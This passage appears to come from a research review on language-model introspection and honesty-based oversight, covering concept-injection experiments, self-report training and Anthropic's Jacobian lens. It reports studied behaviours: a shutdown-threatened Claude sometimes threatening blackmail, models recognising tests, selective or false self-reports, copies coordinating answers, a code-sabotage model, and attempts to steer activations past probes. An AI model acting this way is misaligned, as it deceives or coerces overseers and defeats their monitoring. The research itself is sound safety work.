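Zou and colleagues base their reply on this difference between noticing a state and knowing its cause. They use a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection. In their experiment, they show the model ten labeled words and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with a label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own text as evidence. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right position in 44% to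 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for a random guess among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of control trials.

Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. One group of heads affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. A vector for "bread" contains nothing about position 6, so a model that answers "6" can't simply be putting the injected concept into words. This is some evidence for the extra step between state and report that Lindsey's definition requires.

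It is less clear that the experiment answers Singh's objection. When Zou and colleagues placed a concept word in the text without an injection, the models rarely pointed to it. But one more word in a list of ten hardly stands out, and telling a model that it is obsessed with something is a much stronger manipulation. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials, so accuracy for concepts in general is probably lower.

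## What self-access would mean for situational awareness and oversight

Developers supervise language models mostly by looking at what they write and do. If a model could report its internal states, developers could also ask it about things its behavior doesn't reveal, such as what it is assuming about a task or trying to achieve. Honesty-based oversight means supervision that relies on truthful answers to such questions.

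Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether it knows any news from the last 90 days. Even with the complete training data, a developer could not practically work out what the model knows in every field. A model might also explain how it is reading an ambiguous instruction, or reveal an objective that nobody meant it to have. Binder and colleagues think a model may be better placed than an outside researcher to describe its internal states, because it already uses them to produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists this approach as one of six directions for the field.

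A model's answers about its own states are useful for oversight only if the model has access to those states and is willing to report them, and the supervisor has some way to check the answers. Introspection provides only the access. Suppose a supervisor asks a model whether it took a shortcut on a programming task. The model may say "no" because it lacks access and that is the usual answer, or because it has access and is withholding something, and the supervisor can't tell which from the answer alone.

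A model can also withhold information without intending to deceive. Gemma 3 27B, for example, reported injected concepts far more often after researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse requests.

### Training on checkable answers

Binder and colleagues suggest training models on self-reports that are easy to verify and relying on the skill to carry over to those that are hard to verify. Self-predictions can be checked in large numbers, but there is no comparable way to check an answer about a model's goals. They acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can run it. They also point out that a model might predict its behavior in concrete situations and still be unable to state its general objectives.

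Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to what a supervisor would want by asking models about the reasons behind their decisions. They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute and chose the option with the higher score:

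score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here w₁ is the weight of the first attribute and x₁ is the option's value on it, converted to a common scale. Suppose there were only two attributes, and Macbeth gave ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.9 for floor area would score 40 − 36 = 4, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 would score 24 − 8 = 16. He would choose the second despite its lower ceilings because he dislikes large condos.

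Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't infer this from their own choices, which weren't in the conversation, or from common sense, because the weights were random. Before finetuning, the models gave weights that hardly correlated with the learned ones (0.10 and −0.01).

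Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half and on 100 new characters. They had never taught the models the new characters' choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

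| Weights the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught through choices, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught through choices, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

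These reports are fairly accurate, but the models may not be introspecting. Finetuning on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the model a description of Macbeth, such as that he likes high ceilings. The model could then recite this description as it recites facts about the Macbeth in the play, without drawing on whatever drives the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Singh and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish stored self-knowledge from real-time monitoring. The difference matters for oversight because something unusual in the prompt could change how the model chooses without changing the stored description, which could then be wrong about that decision.

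The result for the models' own weights is the most encouraging one for Binder's proposal, because the training carried over to preferences that the researchers hadn't taught. But these weights aren't random, so common sense could again explain the result. A model that knows what people usually want from a cereal can guess many of its own weights. The new questions were also of the same type as the training questions, and the researchers could check the answers against the models' choices. Binder's proposal most needs the training to generalize to reports that nobody can check this way.

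### Self-knowledge and situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Introspection could add to this knowledge in ways that developers didn't plan. Binder and colleagues argue that a company might keep information about its tests from a model so that the model can't tailor its behavior to them. A model with detailed knowledge of what it knows and how it tends to behave might still infer something about how the company evaluates it.

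Another concern is coordination between copies of a model. If a model can work out what it would say in another conversation, two copies could give matching false answers without communicating. Supervisors who compare answers for consistency would then learn less from agreement.

Binder and colleagues tested whether self-prediction training improves situational awareness, using the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what a model knows about itself and its situation. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks that didn't involve self-prediction and could be learned from examples in the prompt. The self-prediction model scored 0.48 overall, the comparison model 0.49 and the original GPT-4o 0.47. Both finetuned models scored 0.53 when the prompt gave them more information about their situation.

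The only improvement was on Predict Tokens, where the self-prediction model scored 0.41 and the other two models scored 0.26. This task closely resembles the training, so the gain is weak evidence of broader self-knowledge. On a test of coordination between copies, the self-prediction model scored 0, a score that Binder and colleagues consider low, and the original GPT-4o scored −0.05. They found no clear improvement in tests of deliberate underperformance or hidden messages.

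This self-prediction training didn't produce the abilities that Binder and colleagues worry about. It also counts against the hope that training on simple self-reports will lead to broader self-knowledge, since a model that learned to predict the second letter of its answers learned little else about itself. Both conclusions apply to a 2024 model with one narrow kind of training, and Binder and colleagues don't rule out that introspection will help later models coordinate.

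### Selective reports

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey warns that a model with real access to its own states might recognize that its objectives differ from those its developers intended. It could then learn to report its states selectively or misrepresent them, which would be a problem for oversight that relies on the model's honesty. He suggests that interpretability research might then focus mainly on building "lie detectors" that check what models say about themselves. He stresses that the abilities he found are limited and unreliable.

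This problem would be more serious if models used their own states without being asked to introspect, and if they could control those states. Lindsey ran an experiment on each.

In the first, he showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically called the word an accident. Next, he injected the concept vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the answer appeared. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. When it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

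Injecting the vector later, during the question of whether the model had meant the word, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 but also appeared in some other Claude models. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, and Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

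Lindsey's simplest explanation is a circuit that checks how well a word fits the model's earlier activations. Such a circuit needn't represent intentions as such, so the experiment doesn't show that the model looks up a record of what it intended. The experiment also gives supervisors a reason for caution. Lindsey chose the word, so a model that claimed to have meant it was wrong about its own action, even though its answer drew on its internal states.

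In the second experiment, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector for that word. The match was closer than when he told them not to think about the word, but in both cases it was closer than for words he hadn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling them to think about it. In some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of the word faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no influence on the text.

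These models can apparently keep a concept active without writing about it. But Lindsey warns that this may not require introspective awareness. The word is in the prompt, and whatever makes a model write about a topic on request could also strengthen its representation of the topic. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can conceal a state it would otherwise report.

Aoki and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the prompt told the model to maximize a score but not what the score measured. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each turn. The score came from a probe that read a property of the model's activations, such as how positive the sentence seemed. Because the text was fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

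The score rewarded positive sentiment in some sessions and negative sentiment in others, and in the rest it was random. At the middle layer, the activations drifted toward positive sentiment in all three cases, so the drift didn't depend on the feedback. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. If models can't control their states in this way, monitors that read activations may remain reliable. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, though, and the models may have failed because they couldn't work out the rule from the scores, not because they lacked control.

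### Reading test recognition from activations

A supervisor who can't count on a model's willingness to answer can try to read the answer from its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

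To build the lens for one layer, they measured how a small change in that layer's activations would change the activations at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gave a matrix J. To read a particular set of activations h, they calculate

token scores = W · norm(J · h)

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, and norm is the rescaling that comes just before it. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Because J is an average over many texts, it picks out concepts the model is generally ready to talk about, including ones it never mentions in the current text.

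Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, a setup meant to tempt it into blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in this test, but it sometimes threatened to when the researchers switched off the patterns associated with recognizing a test.

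Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it knew the situation was staged. The experiment doesn't prove that recognizing the test prevented blackmail, because switching off a pattern for "fictional" could also affect other parts of the model's reasoning. Still, a developer who saw only the original result would have had no reason to doubt it, and the experiment didn't require asking the model whether it recognized the test.

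The readouts need interpretation, because the same word can mean different things. "Fake" also appeared when Claude read search results written to manipulate it, and when a model trained to sabotage code began answering ordinary programming requests. The word seems to describe the text in the first case and the model's own plan in the second. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so a model may have recognized a test even if no word for that appears. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the study's findings on an open model.

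When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The model therefore seems to base its self-reports on the same representations that the lens reads.

Training a model's self-reports can also change its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect on its decisions. The model became less dishonest in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" appeared in the readouts. When the researchers removed these new representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This effect is useful for improving behavior, but it complicates Binder's proposal, because training meant to make self-reports more accurate may also change the states they describe.

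The lens is best suited to checking self-reports when a model could describe something but doesn't. It is less useful for processes the model can't put into words. Anthropic estimates that the representations the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well without the most active of these representations. Much of what it does therefore depends on processing that neither its own reports nor the lens would reveal.
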